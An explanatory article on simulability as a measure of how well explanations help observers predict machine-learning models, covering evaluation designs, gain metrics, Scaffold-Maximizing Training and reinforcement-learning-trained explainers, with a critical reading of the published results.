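# Training explainers to make AI models predictable, and what a simulability score shows about interpretability

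## What simulability is and how it is measured

Simulability (spelled "simulatability" in many papers) is the degree to which an observer can predict a machine-learning model's outputs, usually with the help of an explanation of the model. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to make such models understandable to people, use it to score explanations. They give an observer some explanations, collect the observer's predictions, and count how many match the model's actual outputs. Since 2020 they have also used the score as a training target for programs that produce explanations.

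Simulability scores are attractive partly because explanation methods disagree, and a score offers a way to rank them without relying on how good their explanations look. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) ran seven popular methods on the same film-review classifier and compared the words that each method marked as most important. The two methods that agreed most shared about half of these words, and every other pair shared less than a third.

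In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) trained explanations directly for a higher simulability score, with a method they named Scaffold-Maximizing Training. It did well on the three tasks they tried. However, they warned that "interpretability" is "a loosely defined concept", so people should be careful about judging explanations on simulability alone, especially where the judgement could affect society. This leaves open what anyone learns about a model when an explainer makes it easier to predict, and what they may then claim about the model to the people it affects.

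### The parts of a test

The task model is the model being explained. It might be a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, or a language model that answers questions. The explainer is the procedure or model that produces the explanations, and the simulator is the person or model that tries to predict the task model's outputs.

Explanations come in several forms. A saliency map weights each part of the input by its importance. For a negative review, most of the weight might fall on "poorly acted" and "slow-moving". A rationale is a justification, either in written sentences or as a selected piece of the input. Concept explanations use larger units than words or pixels. For example, an explainer might report that an image classifier responds to stripes when it labels a picture "zebra". A chain of thought is the text a language model writes as reasoning before its answer.

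### Two senses of the word

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used "simulatability" for a property of the model itself, with no explainer involved. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. This depends on the model's size, so Lipton argued that linear models and decision trees are not automatically interpretable, because a linear model with enough features is harder to work through than a small neural network. He also noted that a decision tree can be far too big to take in as a whole but still quick to follow for any one input, since a single path from root to leaf touches few of its nodes. Even this strict sense may therefore cover two properties, the size of the whole model and the amount of computation needed for one input.

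The other sense of simulability requires only that an observer get the output right. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed experiments in which people receive an explanation and try to reproduce what the model does. The model can be any size. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned this proposal into a definition, calling a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They added that success indicates the person understands why the model produces its outputs, which is a much more debatable claim.

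A model can easily be simulable in one sense but not the other. For example, a network with a billion parameters that outputs "positive" for every review is too large to work through by hand, but any observer could predict its outputs perfectly after seeing a few examples. Work on training explainers uses "simulability" in the observer's sense.

Simulability is often confused with two other properties of explanations, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping these two apart. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do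 with how the model reached it. They thought this might be the worst case, because the judge would act on the explanation. A simulability score records whether predictions of the model's behavior were correct, so it doesn't directly measure faithfulness or plausibility.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, the simulator predicts the task model's output on a given input. The correct prediction is whatever the model outputs, even if that output is wrong. If the model classifies a positive review as negative, the correct prediction is "negative".

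Doshi-Velez and Kim first described the task as one in which a person sees an input with an explanation for that input and predicts the model's output. Hase and Bansal pointed out that many explanation methods make this trivial. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to the task model's behaviour around one input and displays a predicted probability, so the person can just copy the answer. They therefore used different examples for explaining and for testing. Their participants, undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, first studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations, then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new inputs again. Hase and Bansal credited any improvement to the explanations, though practice alone may help a little because participants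 see the test inputs twice.

In counterfactual simulation, the simulator sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then predicts what the model will do when the input changes. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a harder task, in which a person works out what would have to change in the input for the model to give a desired output. Hase and Bansal supplied the changed input and asked only for the prediction, because that is easier to run at scale than collecting people's own edits. Most later work follows them.

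One of Hase and Bansal's test items shows how an explanation can help. The model had labelled the sentence "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version began "Mostly just bothers" and kept the words "funny" and "moment". LIME's explanation of the original gave those two words positive weight and "sucks" a small negative weight. Since the edit kept the positive words and replaced the negative one with a near-synonym, a reader could infer that the label would stay positive, and it did. Three of six responses to this item were right without explanations, and five of six were right with explanations from LIME or one other method. Hase and Bansal chose the item as a success story, so it illustrates how explanations can help but not how often they do.

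A simulability score depends heavily on which changed inputs the experimenter chooses. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes several problems with earlier choices. Changing one feature at a time misses the interactions between features that large models respond to. Inserting random words, or letting a language model edit freely, produces unrealistic inputs. Changing the input too much tests the wrong thing. In an example the paper takes from earlier work, a model says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. Even if that explanation is honest, a simulator can't use it to predict whether the model will say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill without also knowing what the model believes about dollar bills. Mayne and colleagues avoided these problems by pairing real records from tables of data, such as two heart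 patients whose descriptions differ in at most two features.

### From accuracy to gain

The simulator's accuracy is a poor score, though an obvious one. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gave two reasons. The simulator may guess the model's output from the input alone, or the explanation may just restate the output, a problem called label leakage.

Guessing from the input becomes a bigger problem as the task model gets more accurate. The film-review classifier that Pruthi and colleagues studied was right on 93.5% of reviews, so a reader who judged every review correctly would match it 93.5% of the time without knowing anything about it. Hase and Bansal balanced their test items so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. A person who always guessed the true label would then match the model only half the time. They also balanced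 the counterfactual items, so that the model's output changed in half of them.

Balancing does not remove everything a simulator can pick up without explanations, so the standard remedy is a baseline. The same simulator, or one just like it, predicts the same cases without the explanations, and the experimenter subtracts:

$$\text{simulation gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

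Here $\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}$ and $\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$ are the fractions of cases that the simulator predicts correctly with and without explanations. In counterfactual simulation, the baseline simulator sees the original input and the model's output on it, but not the explanation.

Gains have a ceiling problem. A simulator that already predicts 90 cases in 100 can gain at most 10 points, while one that starts at 70 can gain 30. Mayne and colleagues therefore divided the gain by the largest gain possible, and named the result Normalized Simulatability Gain:

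$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose explanations take one simulator from 70 correct predictions in 100 to 85. The raw gain is 15 points out of a possible 30, so the normalized gain is 0.5. Another simulator goes from 90 to 95, a raw gain of 5 points out of a possible 10, so its normalized gain is also 0.5. In both cases, the number of errors fell by half. A value of 1 means that the simulator became perfect, and 0 means that the explanations did not change its accuracy. A negative value means that they made its predictions less accurate. Negative values can go below −1. For example, a fall from 90 correct predictions to 75 gives −1.5.

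Neither number is enough by itself. The normalized gain makes simulators with different starting points comparable, but it doesn't show their final accuracy, and a simulator that is still wrong 15 times in 100 is less reliable than one that is wrong 5 times. The gain also becomes unstable as baseline accuracy approaches 100%. If 98 of 100 predictions are correct at the start, one more correct prediction moves the normalized gain from 0 to 0.5. Mayne and colleagues acknowledged that the gain's variance grows as the denominator shrinks, which is one reason the choice of simulator and test cases matters so much.

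They tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions, using the models' explanations of their own answers, and averaged the results over five other models that acted as simulators. The explanations raised the simulators' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Expressed as normalized gains, the same results ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. One experiment can therefore be reported as raising accuracy by about ten points or as fixing about a third of the wrong predictions, and the second sounds much more impressive.

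### The teacher-student test

Pruthi and colleagues wanted a test that could run on thousands of examples and that an explainer could not pass by giving away the answer. Their design resembles Hase and Bansal's forward simulation, but a machine-learning model replaces the undergraduate. They call the task model the teacher and the simulator the student.

This way of testing explanations was introduced with an example about university admissions. An applicant wants to know how a committee decides, and studies old applications along with their outcomes. If the committee had also given an informative reason for each decision, studying those reasons should make the applicant better at predicting decisions on applications that come without them. A reason such as "We received far too many applications" would not help, because it could apply to any rejection.

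The test proper runs like this. The teacher produces outputs for a set of $n$ inputs. One student trains on these inputs and outputs. Another student of the same kind trains on the same material plus an explanation for each example. Then both predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs, and neither gets any explanations. The accuracy of a student $f_S$ with respect to a teacher $f_T$ is

$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbb{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\right]$$

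that is, the share of test inputs $x$ on which the two outputs match. The value of the explanations is the accuracy of the student who had them minus the accuracy of the student who did not. The true labels play no part at any stage.

The student gets no explanations during testing, so an explanation can't raise the score simply by encoding the answer to its training example. Pruthi and colleagues noted that a student could still copy the teacher exactly if an explanation listed all of the teacher's weights. To prevent this, they allowed only formats that people can read, such as highlighted words, and used students whose architecture differs from the teacher's. They also checked that the score responds to the quality of the explanations. When they randomly deleted increasing amounts of highlighting from human annotators' explanations, student accuracy fell (the correlation between the amount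 of noise and accuracy was −0.72).

The test measures how much a particular student gains from the explanations, so its result depends on choices that have nothing to do with the explainer. One such choice is how the student uses the explanations. Pruthi and colleagues tried two methods. In attention regularization, training pushes the student's attention (the weights it places on different words as it processes them) towards the words the explanation highlights. In multitask learning, the student also learns to predict which words the explanation will highlight.

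The choice of student model and training procedure can change how explanation methods rank. DeepLIFT is a saliency method that compares a model's internal activity on an input with its activity on a neutral reference. Among ten conditions, which included random highlighting and no highlighting, DeepLIFT tied for last when the student was the language model BERT-base trained with multitask learning. When the same student was trained with attention regularization, DeepLIFT was near the top, with an average rank of 4. It ranked second when the student was BERT-large, a bigger version of the model, trained with multitask learning. Explanations taken from the teacher's own attention weights ranked first with all of these students, so the test is not arbitrary. Pruthi and colleagues found an average agreement between rankings of 0.52 across all combinations of student and training procedure, on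 a scale where 1 is identical order and −1 is reversed order. When they changed only settings such as the learning rate of one student, the agreement was 0.95.

Some student models improve with almost any highlighting. One with no attention mechanism reached 71.1% after training on 4,000 examples without explanations, and 75.8% when the explanations highlighted randomly chosen words. A gain over random explanations is therefore more informative than a gain over no explanations.

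The number of training examples also matters, because a student with few examples can gain a lot from a hint about where to look, while a student with many can work out the teacher's behaviour from the outputs alone. On a question-answering task, explanations added 7.9 points with 250 examples, 2.9 points with 4,000, and nothing with 16,000, even though the explanations were no worse. Pruthi and colleagues recommended averaging over several kinds of student, training procedures and amounts of data, and checking the outcome with the people the explanations are for. When they tried such a check with 30 crowdworkers, they found no statistically significant difference between explanation types.

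### The same explanations under two tests

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) scored the same set of explanations by both counterfactual simulation and a teacher-student test. Their task models were three small open-weight language models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B), which answered questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD 2.0 dataset. The passages don't answer some of the questions, and the right response to those is to abstain. Hong and Roth formed 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. The task model answered the first question, and an explanation accompanied its answer. The simulator then had to predict the task model's answer to the second question.

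The explanations came from two sources. The first was MExGen, a method that altered pieces of the passage, recorded how much the task model's answer changed, and ranked the sentences and words by their influence. Hong and Roth put the top-ranked sentence, word, or both into fixed English templates along the lines of "the model mainly relies on the following sentence". They also had another language model rewrite the same material as fluent prose. The second source was the task model, which wrote either a short justification after its answer or a chain of thought before it.

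In the judge-based test, GPT-5-mini predicted each second answer once without the explanation and once with it. In the teacher-student test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained on either the task model's answers alone or both its answers and explanations. It then answered new questions with the passage but without explanations. The table shows the percentage-point gains in exact matches for two of the three task models.

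| Explanation | Llama, judge | Llama, student | Mistral, judge | Mistral, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 3.3 |
| Template with sentence | 16.9 | −1.0 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Template with sentence and word | 8.9 | −1.0 | 8.1 | 0.1 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Fluent rewriting | 1.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Template with word | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |

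For Llama, the sentence template is the second-best explanation under the judge but ties for worst when used to train the student. For Mistral, the top-ranked explanation also changes. Justifications written after the answer beat chains of thought in training, although chains of thought helped the judge more than six times as much. The small negative numbers deserve little weight, since one point is about twelve questions out of 1,204, but the drop from 16.9 to nothing is too large to dismiss.

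Hong and Roth explained the gap by noting that the judge uses an explanation immediately to answer one question, while the student has to learn something from many explanations that still helps when none are given. This is reasonable, but their set-up suggests a simpler cause as well. The prompts they print for the judge contain both questions, the first answer and the explanation, but not the passage. A template that quotes a sentence therefore gives the judge text it otherwise lacks, whereas the student always has the passage. Quoting text cannot explain the whole gain, because randomly chosen sentences gained only 4.5 points for Llama, against 16.9 for the sentences MExGen selected. Still, the fluent rewriting, which drew on the same selected material without reproducing the sentence in full, gained only 1.7.

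The chains of thought raise a similar doubt. Hong and Roth gave the judge one model's chain of thought and had it predict another model's answers. Mistral's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy on Qwen's answers by 21.8 points, and Qwen's own reasoning raised it by 22.3. Nearly all of that gain therefore came from information about the passage and the question that would help predict any competent reader's answers. Hong and Roth reached much the same conclusion, and gave signals specific to each model a secondary role.

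The scores also depended on the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, chains of thought remained far ahead for Llama at 17.9 points, but the sentence template fell from 16.9 to 3.9, level with the template that added a word. In the teacher-student test, Hong and Roth trained only one kind of student, a three-billion-parameter model, so a gain near zero could mean that the explanation was uninformative or that the student failed to learn from a good one.

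## Training an explainer through a student model

The teacher-student test ranks existing explainers, but Fernandes and colleagues used the student's success to improve the explainer in a method called Scaffold-Maximizing Training, or SMaT. A student learns from the explanations, the explainer changes according to how well that student predicts the teacher, and the cycle repeats. The name comes from education research, where "scaffolding" means the support a teacher gives pupils to help them learn.

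### Two nested problems

SMaT has two models and two explainers. The teacher $T$ is the task model and stays fixed. The student $S_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, which change as it learns. The teacher's explainer $E_{\phi_T}$ has adjustable parameters $\phi_T$ and produces a saliency map of the teacher for any input $x$. The student's explainer $E_{\phi_S}$ does the same for the student. Each map spreads a total weight of 1 over the parts of the input.

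The inner problem is to train the student, along with its explainer, to minimize this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}\big(S_\theta(x), T(x)\big) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}\big(E_{\phi_S}(S_\theta, x),\, E_{\phi_T}(T, x)\big)$$

The first term grows when the student's output differs from the teacher's, and the second, weighted by $\beta$, grows when their saliency maps differ. On a film review, the student therefore learns to output "negative" when the teacher does and to rely on the same words.

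The outer problem is to find the best explainer. Let $\theta^*(\phi_T)$ be the weights a student ends up with after training on explanations from an explainer with parameters $\phi_T$. The best parameters are then

$$\phi_T^* = \arg\min_{\phi_T}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}\big(S_{\theta^*(\phi_T)}(x), T(x)\big)\right]$$

where the average runs over inputs that the student did not train on. This formula has no explanation term, so the explainer can lower the loss only through what the student has learned. A conference poster by Fernandes and colleagues called it the "crucial insight" that the best student depends on the teacher's explainer, and this is why the problem needs two levels. They minimized a loss instead of maximizing accuracy because accuracy is harder to optimize. It changes only when a prediction flips, so it usually gives no hint about which small adjustment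 would help.

A method can use two-level training without training for simulability. *MetaGMT* (2025) describes an inner and an outer loop for explaining graph neural networks, which are models that work on networks of linked items. Its outer loop compares predictions with the true class and updates the model and the explainer together. SMaT's outer loop compares the student's predictions with the teacher's, including the teacher's mistakes, and does not update the teacher.

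### A gradient through a gradient

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For SMaT's explainer, this calculation has to include the explainer's effect on the student's learning. A change in $\phi_T$ changes the saliency maps, which alter the student's gradients and therefore its weights and its errors on new inputs.

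The mathematics is easiest to see for a single step. With step size $\eta$, the student moves from $\theta$ to

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{student}}(\theta, \phi_T)$$

If we treat the starting weights $\theta$ as fixed, the chain rule gives the gradient for the explainer:

$$\nabla_{\phi_T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}(\theta') = -\eta\beta\; \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}}{\partial \phi_T\, \partial \theta}\; \nabla_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}(\theta')$$

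The second derivative, the "gradient through a gradient", contains only the explanation loss because the other part of the student's loss doesn't depend on $\phi_T$. Following this gradient downhill changes the explanations so that the update they produce in the student lines up better with the update that would reduce its errors on held-out inputs. The objective therefore scores an explanation by its effect on the student's learning and has no term for whether it reflects how the teacher reached its output.

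A full training run has many such steps, and differentiating through all of them takes a lot of compute and memory. In *Teaching with Commentaries*, Raghu and colleagues (2021) did this for a related problem, where the goal was to learn notes on training data that help a model learn its task. They trained a student, stored the whole computation, and passed the gradient of the student's validation loss back through the run. Because they optimized over a student's whole training run, they expected the notes to work for new students too. In *Making Scalable Meta Learning Practical*, Choe, Mehta and colleagues attribute the poor scaling of such methods to their "tremendous compute/memory costs" and unstable training, and propose an algorithm that needs less compute and memory.

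Fernandes and colleagues took a shortcut. They differentiated through one student step only, and they trained the student and the explainer side by side without ever restarting the student. On film reviews, one round of training goes like this:

1. The teacher labels a batch of reviews, and its explainer produces a saliency map for each one.
2. The student labels the same reviews, and its explainer produces maps of its own. The student and its explainer both take one step that reduces the student's loss.
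3. The student takes a further trial step, called a pilot update.
4. The trial version of the student predicts the teacher's labels on other reviews, with no explanations.
5. The gradient of its loss passes back through the trial step to the teacher's explainer, which takes one step of its own.
6. The program throws the trial weights away, and the next round starts from the student as it was before the trial.

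Fernandes and colleagues found that the pilot update made training more stable. But with this shortcut, the explainer learns what helps this particular student at its current stage, which may not be what would help a beginner over a whole course of training. The published scores come from students that trained alongside the explainer. Fernandes and colleagues report no test in which a new student learns from the finished explainer, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the benefit a new student would get.

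### One weight per attention head

SMaT can in principle train any explainer whose output changes smoothly with its parameters. Fernandes and colleagues tried it on one kind, which builds saliency maps from the teacher's attention.

In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, every layer contains several attention heads. Each head computes its own weights for how strongly to draw on each part of the input. Making a single saliency map means picking one head or combining them, and there may be hundreds. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun et al., 2020) had used attention to estimate translation quality. The best single head did significantly better than averages over heads in every language pair, but finding it required human quality scores. SMaT selects heads by how well the student does, so it needs no human labels to choose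 them.

For an input with $L$ parts, the explainer first takes a score for each part $j$ from each head $h$:

$$a_{hj} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} q_{hi} \cdot k_{hj}$$

Here $q_{hi}$ is the "query" vector of part $i$ and $k_{hj}$ is the "key" vector of part $j$. Head $h$ calculates its attention from these vectors, so $a_{hj}$ is the raw attention that part $j$ receives, averaged over all the positions that attend to it. The explainer multiplies each head's scores by a weight $\lambda^h$ and adds them up across heads. A function called softmax then turns the sums into positive numbers that add up to 1, which gives part $j$ its place in the saliency map:

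$$e_j = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_h \lambda^h a_{hj}\big)}{\sum_{m=1}^{L} \exp\big(\sum_h \lambda^h a_{hm}\big)}$$

This explainer learns only the weights $\lambda^h$, 48 for the film-review classifier and 144 for each of the other two teachers. The weights determine which of the teacher's heads are shown, but they are the same for every input, so the explainer can't create a separate message for each one. This should make it harder to encode the teacher's answer in the explanation, as some earlier explainers trained for simulability learned to do.

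The weights come from the parameters $\phi_T$ through a function called sparsemax:

$$\lambda = \text{sparsemax}(\phi_T) = \arg\min_{p} \lVert p - \phi_T \rVert_2$$

where $p$ ranges over all lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Sparsemax picks the list closest to $\phi_T$, and that list often contains zeros. For example, parameters of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 become weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give roughly 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20, and it never gives exactly zero. All heads start with equal weight, and by the end of training only a small subset still counts. Where these heads sit depends on the task. Many of the selected heads in the image classifier were in its last layers, while the translation model showed the opposite pattern.

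The choice between sparsemax and softmax made a large difference. With 4,200 examples on the translation task, students trained with SMaT reached a correlation of 0.863 with the teacher under sparsemax but only 0.744 under softmax, which was below the 0.772 reached by students without any explanations. The result for plain averaging over the teacher's heads also fell, from 0.819 to 0.735. An equal average of the teacher's heads is the same explanation under either function, so the drop probably occurred because the student's explainer uses the function too. If so, the same explanation helped or harmed the student depending on how the student's explainer built its own map.

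A model can also learn head weights without a student. *CometKiwi* (2022) describes a translation-quality model that learns a weight for each head during ordinary training. Its developers used the weights to help find heads that make good explanations, especially for language pairs with no labelled examples. Unlike SMaT's weights, which are trained to help a student imitate the model, these are trained for the model's own task.

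### Results on three tasks

Fernandes and colleagues compared SMaT with five fixed explainers and with a baseline that used no explanations. Two of the explainers averaged the teacher's attention, one over all heads and the other over only the heads in the last layer. The other three used gradients of the teacher's output with respect to the input. "Gradient L2" measures how strongly the output would react to a small change in each part of the input. "Gradient × input" multiplies that gradient by the input, and "integrated gradients" adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

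The first task was to classify film reviews from the IMDB dataset as positive or negative. The second was to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-100 into 100 categories. The third was translation quality estimation, in which a model reads a sentence and its machine translation and predicts the score human experts would give the translation. The students had far fewer examples than the teachers. The table gives the median result of five students. For the first two tasks, the result is the percentage of test cases on which student and teacher agree. For the third, it is the correlation between their scores.

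| Task | Student's examples | No explanations | Best fixed explainer | SMaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 500 | 81.72 | 84.83 (gradient × input) | 91.48 |
| Film reviews | 1,000 | 83.44 | 85.72 (attention, all layers) | 92.56 |
| Film reviews | 2,000 | 84.84 | 91.47 (attention, last layer) | 92.84 |
| Photographs | 2,250 | 81.16 | 82.53 (attention, all layers) | 83.09 |
| Photographs | 4,500 | 84.02 | 84.81 (attention, all layers) | 85.42 |
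| Photographs | 9,000 | 85.20 | 85.92 (attention, all layers) | 85.96 |
| Translation quality | 2,100 | 0.746 | 0.812 (attention, all layers) | 0.816 |
| Translation quality | 4,200 | 0.772 | 0.854 (gradient L2) | 0.863 |
| Translation quality | 8,400 | 0.789 | 0.864 (gradient L2) | 0.856 |

SMaT's strongest results by far were on the film reviews. It removed slightly more than half of the students' errors at every training set size, and a student taught with SMaT on 500 examples did as well as one taught with the best fixed explainer on 2,000. However, SMaT's lead over fixed explainers shrank from 6.7 points with 500 examples to 1.4 with 2,000. The best fixed explainer also differed at each size, so someone using fixed explainers would have had to try several to find it.

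On the photographs, SMaT, which learns which heads to show, beat averaging over all heads by about 0.6 points with the two smaller sets of examples. With 9,000 examples, the difference was 0.04 points, much less than the variation between students.

In translation quality estimation, gradient L2 had the highest median at the largest training set size. The interquartile ranges for gradient L2 and SMaT overlap, so this doesn't establish that gradient L2 is better, but it undercuts the claim that SMaT is. SMaT also got worse between 4,200 and 8,400 examples. Fernandes and colleagues attribute this to chance, since a random sample of examples may contain too many from one language pair. Their earlier preprint, which did not include gradient L2, reported that SMaT beat every fixed explainer at every size on this task.

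The translation results also show how much predicting a model differs from predicting the truth. The best students' scores had a correlation of about 0.86 with the teacher's scores, which had a correlation of only 0.63 with the human experts' scores.

### How fair the comparison was

The student always used an attention-based explainer, so when it learned from gradient explanations, training pushed its attention towards a map made from the teacher's gradients. There is reason to suspect that this favours attention explanations, though Fernandes and colleagues do not discuss the possibility. The student can reproduce a map of the teacher's attention by attending in the same way, but its attention may not be able to closely match a map of the teacher's gradients, even if that map describes the teacher well.

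The choice of $\beta$ may add to this. Fernandes and colleagues set it to 5 for attention explainers and 0.2 for gradient explainers, because smaller values worked better for gradients. This was a sensible way to give each method its best chance, but it also gave the gradient explanations much less influence on the student. Gradient L2 still had strong results on the translation task, so the design does not rule out success for gradient methods.

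Other choices may have made the fixed explainers perform worse. Fernandes and colleagues kept all the scores in each explanation, while Pruthi and colleagues had kept only the highest-scoring words. Fernandes and colleagues suggested that this difference might explain why fixed explainers did worse in their experiments than in Pruthi's. To save computing time, they also computed integrated gradients with 10 steps along the path when training students, but they used 50 when comparing the maps with human judgements.

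It's also unclear which data the outer problem used. The equations average it over $\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}$, which is also the symbol for the held-out examples on which Fernandes and colleagues measure simulability. Taken literally, this would mean that the explainer trained on the same examples later used to score it. The appendix doesn't resolve this. The instructions for the published code, *learning scaffold*, show a training function that takes a training set and a validation set, which suggests that the outer step used validation data rather than test data. The explainer also had at most 144 weights to adjust, which left little room to memorize test answers. Still, SMaT set those weights using the teacher's outputs on extra examples, which the fixed explainers did not have.

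### Whether the explanations look right to people

Fernandes and colleagues also checked how plausible the explanations were. For film reviews, they used a separate dataset in which people had marked the words that justify each label. They scored the explainers by AUC, the chance that a marked word gets a higher weight than an unmarked one. Random weights would score 0.5. SMaT scored 0.73, compared with 0.68 for attention averaged over all layers and 0.65 for gradient L2. The best single attention head scored 0.75, but identifying it required human labels.

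Their figures only partly support their conclusion that simulability is a good proxy for plausibility. With 1,000 training examples, the six explainers ranked the same on both measures, except that gradient L2 and last-layer attention swapped places. With 2,000 examples, last-layer attention was the best fixed explainer for teaching students, but its plausibility (AUC 0.61) was below that of both gradient L2 and attention over all layers. A fixed explainer's maps do not depend on how many examples the student gets, so its plausibility stayed the same while its usefulness to students changed.

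For the photographs, three volunteers looked at an image with four unlabelled explanations in random order, and ranked them by how well each matched the way they would explain a similar decision. SMaT came first, with a rating of 4.3 on TrueSkill, a system for rating game players. Attention over all layers got 0.7, and the two gradient methods shown got −2.1 and −2.7. Gradient L2 was not included. The gap between SMaT and the rest is wide, but the volunteers were graduates or graduate students whom the researchers knew, and three people are too few to represent users in general.

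The translation results were closer. On the words of the original sentence, SMaT scored an AUC of 0.66 and gradient L2 scored 0.67. On the words of the translation, SMaT scored 0.60 and gradient L2 scored 0.59. The best single head, again chosen with human labels, reached 0.66 on the translated words.

### What went untested

No person had to predict what the teacher would do in any of these experiments. The volunteers judged whether an explanation resembled their own reasoning, which someone can do without being able to predict the model. It is also doubtful that a machine student can stand in for a person here. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points out that Pruthi and colleagues did not design their automatic test to copy a study with people, and that their results with people differed significantly from those with machine students.

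SMaT's students also use explanations in a way people can't. A saliency map adjusts a student's weights over many rounds of training, whereas a person usually reads an explanation once and draws a conclusion. Hong and Roth correlated their judge's gains with their trained student's, and the correlations for template explanations were weaker than for the other kinds, or negative. The templates came from a fixed method, so this doesn't test SMaT, but it gives little reason to expect that a map that trains a student well will also help a reader.

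No experiment checked whether the highlighted parts of the input caused the teacher's output. A simple way to check would be to delete the highlighted words from a review and see whether the teacher's label changes more often than when other words are deleted. ERASER, the benchmark that supplied the human-marked film reviews, includes measures of this kind. Fernandes and colleagues mention them but used only the human markings. They also acknowledge that other researchers had questioned whether attention is a faithful explanation. SMaT's maps come from the teacher's own attention, but a head can attend strongly to a word that has little effect on the label. The outer problem would still favour that head if showing its attention to the student helped the student learn.

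## Training language models to write explanations that predict behaviour

SMaT's explainer could only choose which of the teacher's attention heads to show. A language model can write explanations in sentences, so it can give a rule, an exception, or the reason for a particular answer. However, SMaT's training method needs explanations that change smoothly, and sentences don't, because a word such as "not" is either there or missing. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by trying whole explanations and making the successful ones more likely.

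### A simulator's success as the reward

In the simplest version, the task model gives an output and the explainer writes several explanations of it. The simulator reads one explanation at a time and predicts the task model's output on another input. The explanation gets a reward of 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then adjusts the explainer's weights so that explanations with high rewards become more likely, and the process repeats with new inputs.

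Let $p_\phi(e \mid x)$ be the probability that an explainer with weights $\phi$ writes explanation $e$ for input $x$, and let $r(e)$ be the reward. The gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[r(e)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[r(e)\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(e \mid x)\right]$$

The simulator affects this formula only through the number $r(e)$, so the calculation needs no gradient from the simulator. The simulator can therefore be a commercial model whose weights are secret, or even a person, although training needs far more predictions than people could easily supply.

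A common variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each explanation with the others written for the same input. If the rewards in the group have mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $s$, explanation $i$ counts with weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

instead of its raw reward. Suppose two of four explanations succeed. The successful ones get a weight of 1 and become more likely, and the others get −1 and become less likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, every weight is 0 and the explainer learns nothing from that input. A good explanation therefore has to turn up by chance before training can favour it.

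Hase and colleagues had already optimized written explanations for simulability in 2020, with a penalty for label leakage. Some newer methods don't use a simulator. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses edited prompts to identify which factors changed a model's decision, then uses GRPO to reward the model for mentioning those factors and no others. *RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models, which score other models' responses during training. If the explainer proposes that a reward model favours concrete examples, the method adds examples to a low-scoring response and removes them from a high-scoring one. The evidence for the explanation is strongest when the first score rises and the second falls.

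In direct tests like these, a good explanation can't fail because a simulator misread it. But the tests check only whether a factor matters, and an edit rarely changes only that factor. For instance, adding examples to a response also makes it longer, and the reward model may score it higher only because of its length.

### Seen and unseen cases

In *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness*, Malladi and Srivastava used GRPO to train OPeX, an 8-billion-parameter explainer that describes other models. The reward combines two scores. Recoverability measures how well an explanation recovers the task model's predictions on examples given to the explainer, and simulability measures how well it predicts the task model's outputs on new examples. If the reward used only recoverability, an explanation could easily score well by listing every example with its output,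 even though the list would be useless for anything else.

OPeX reached about 0.99 on recoverability and 0.85 on simulability. It outperformed much larger models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, as well as explanations written by people. The lower simulability score is unsurprising, since a short description usually fits the cases it came from better than new ones.

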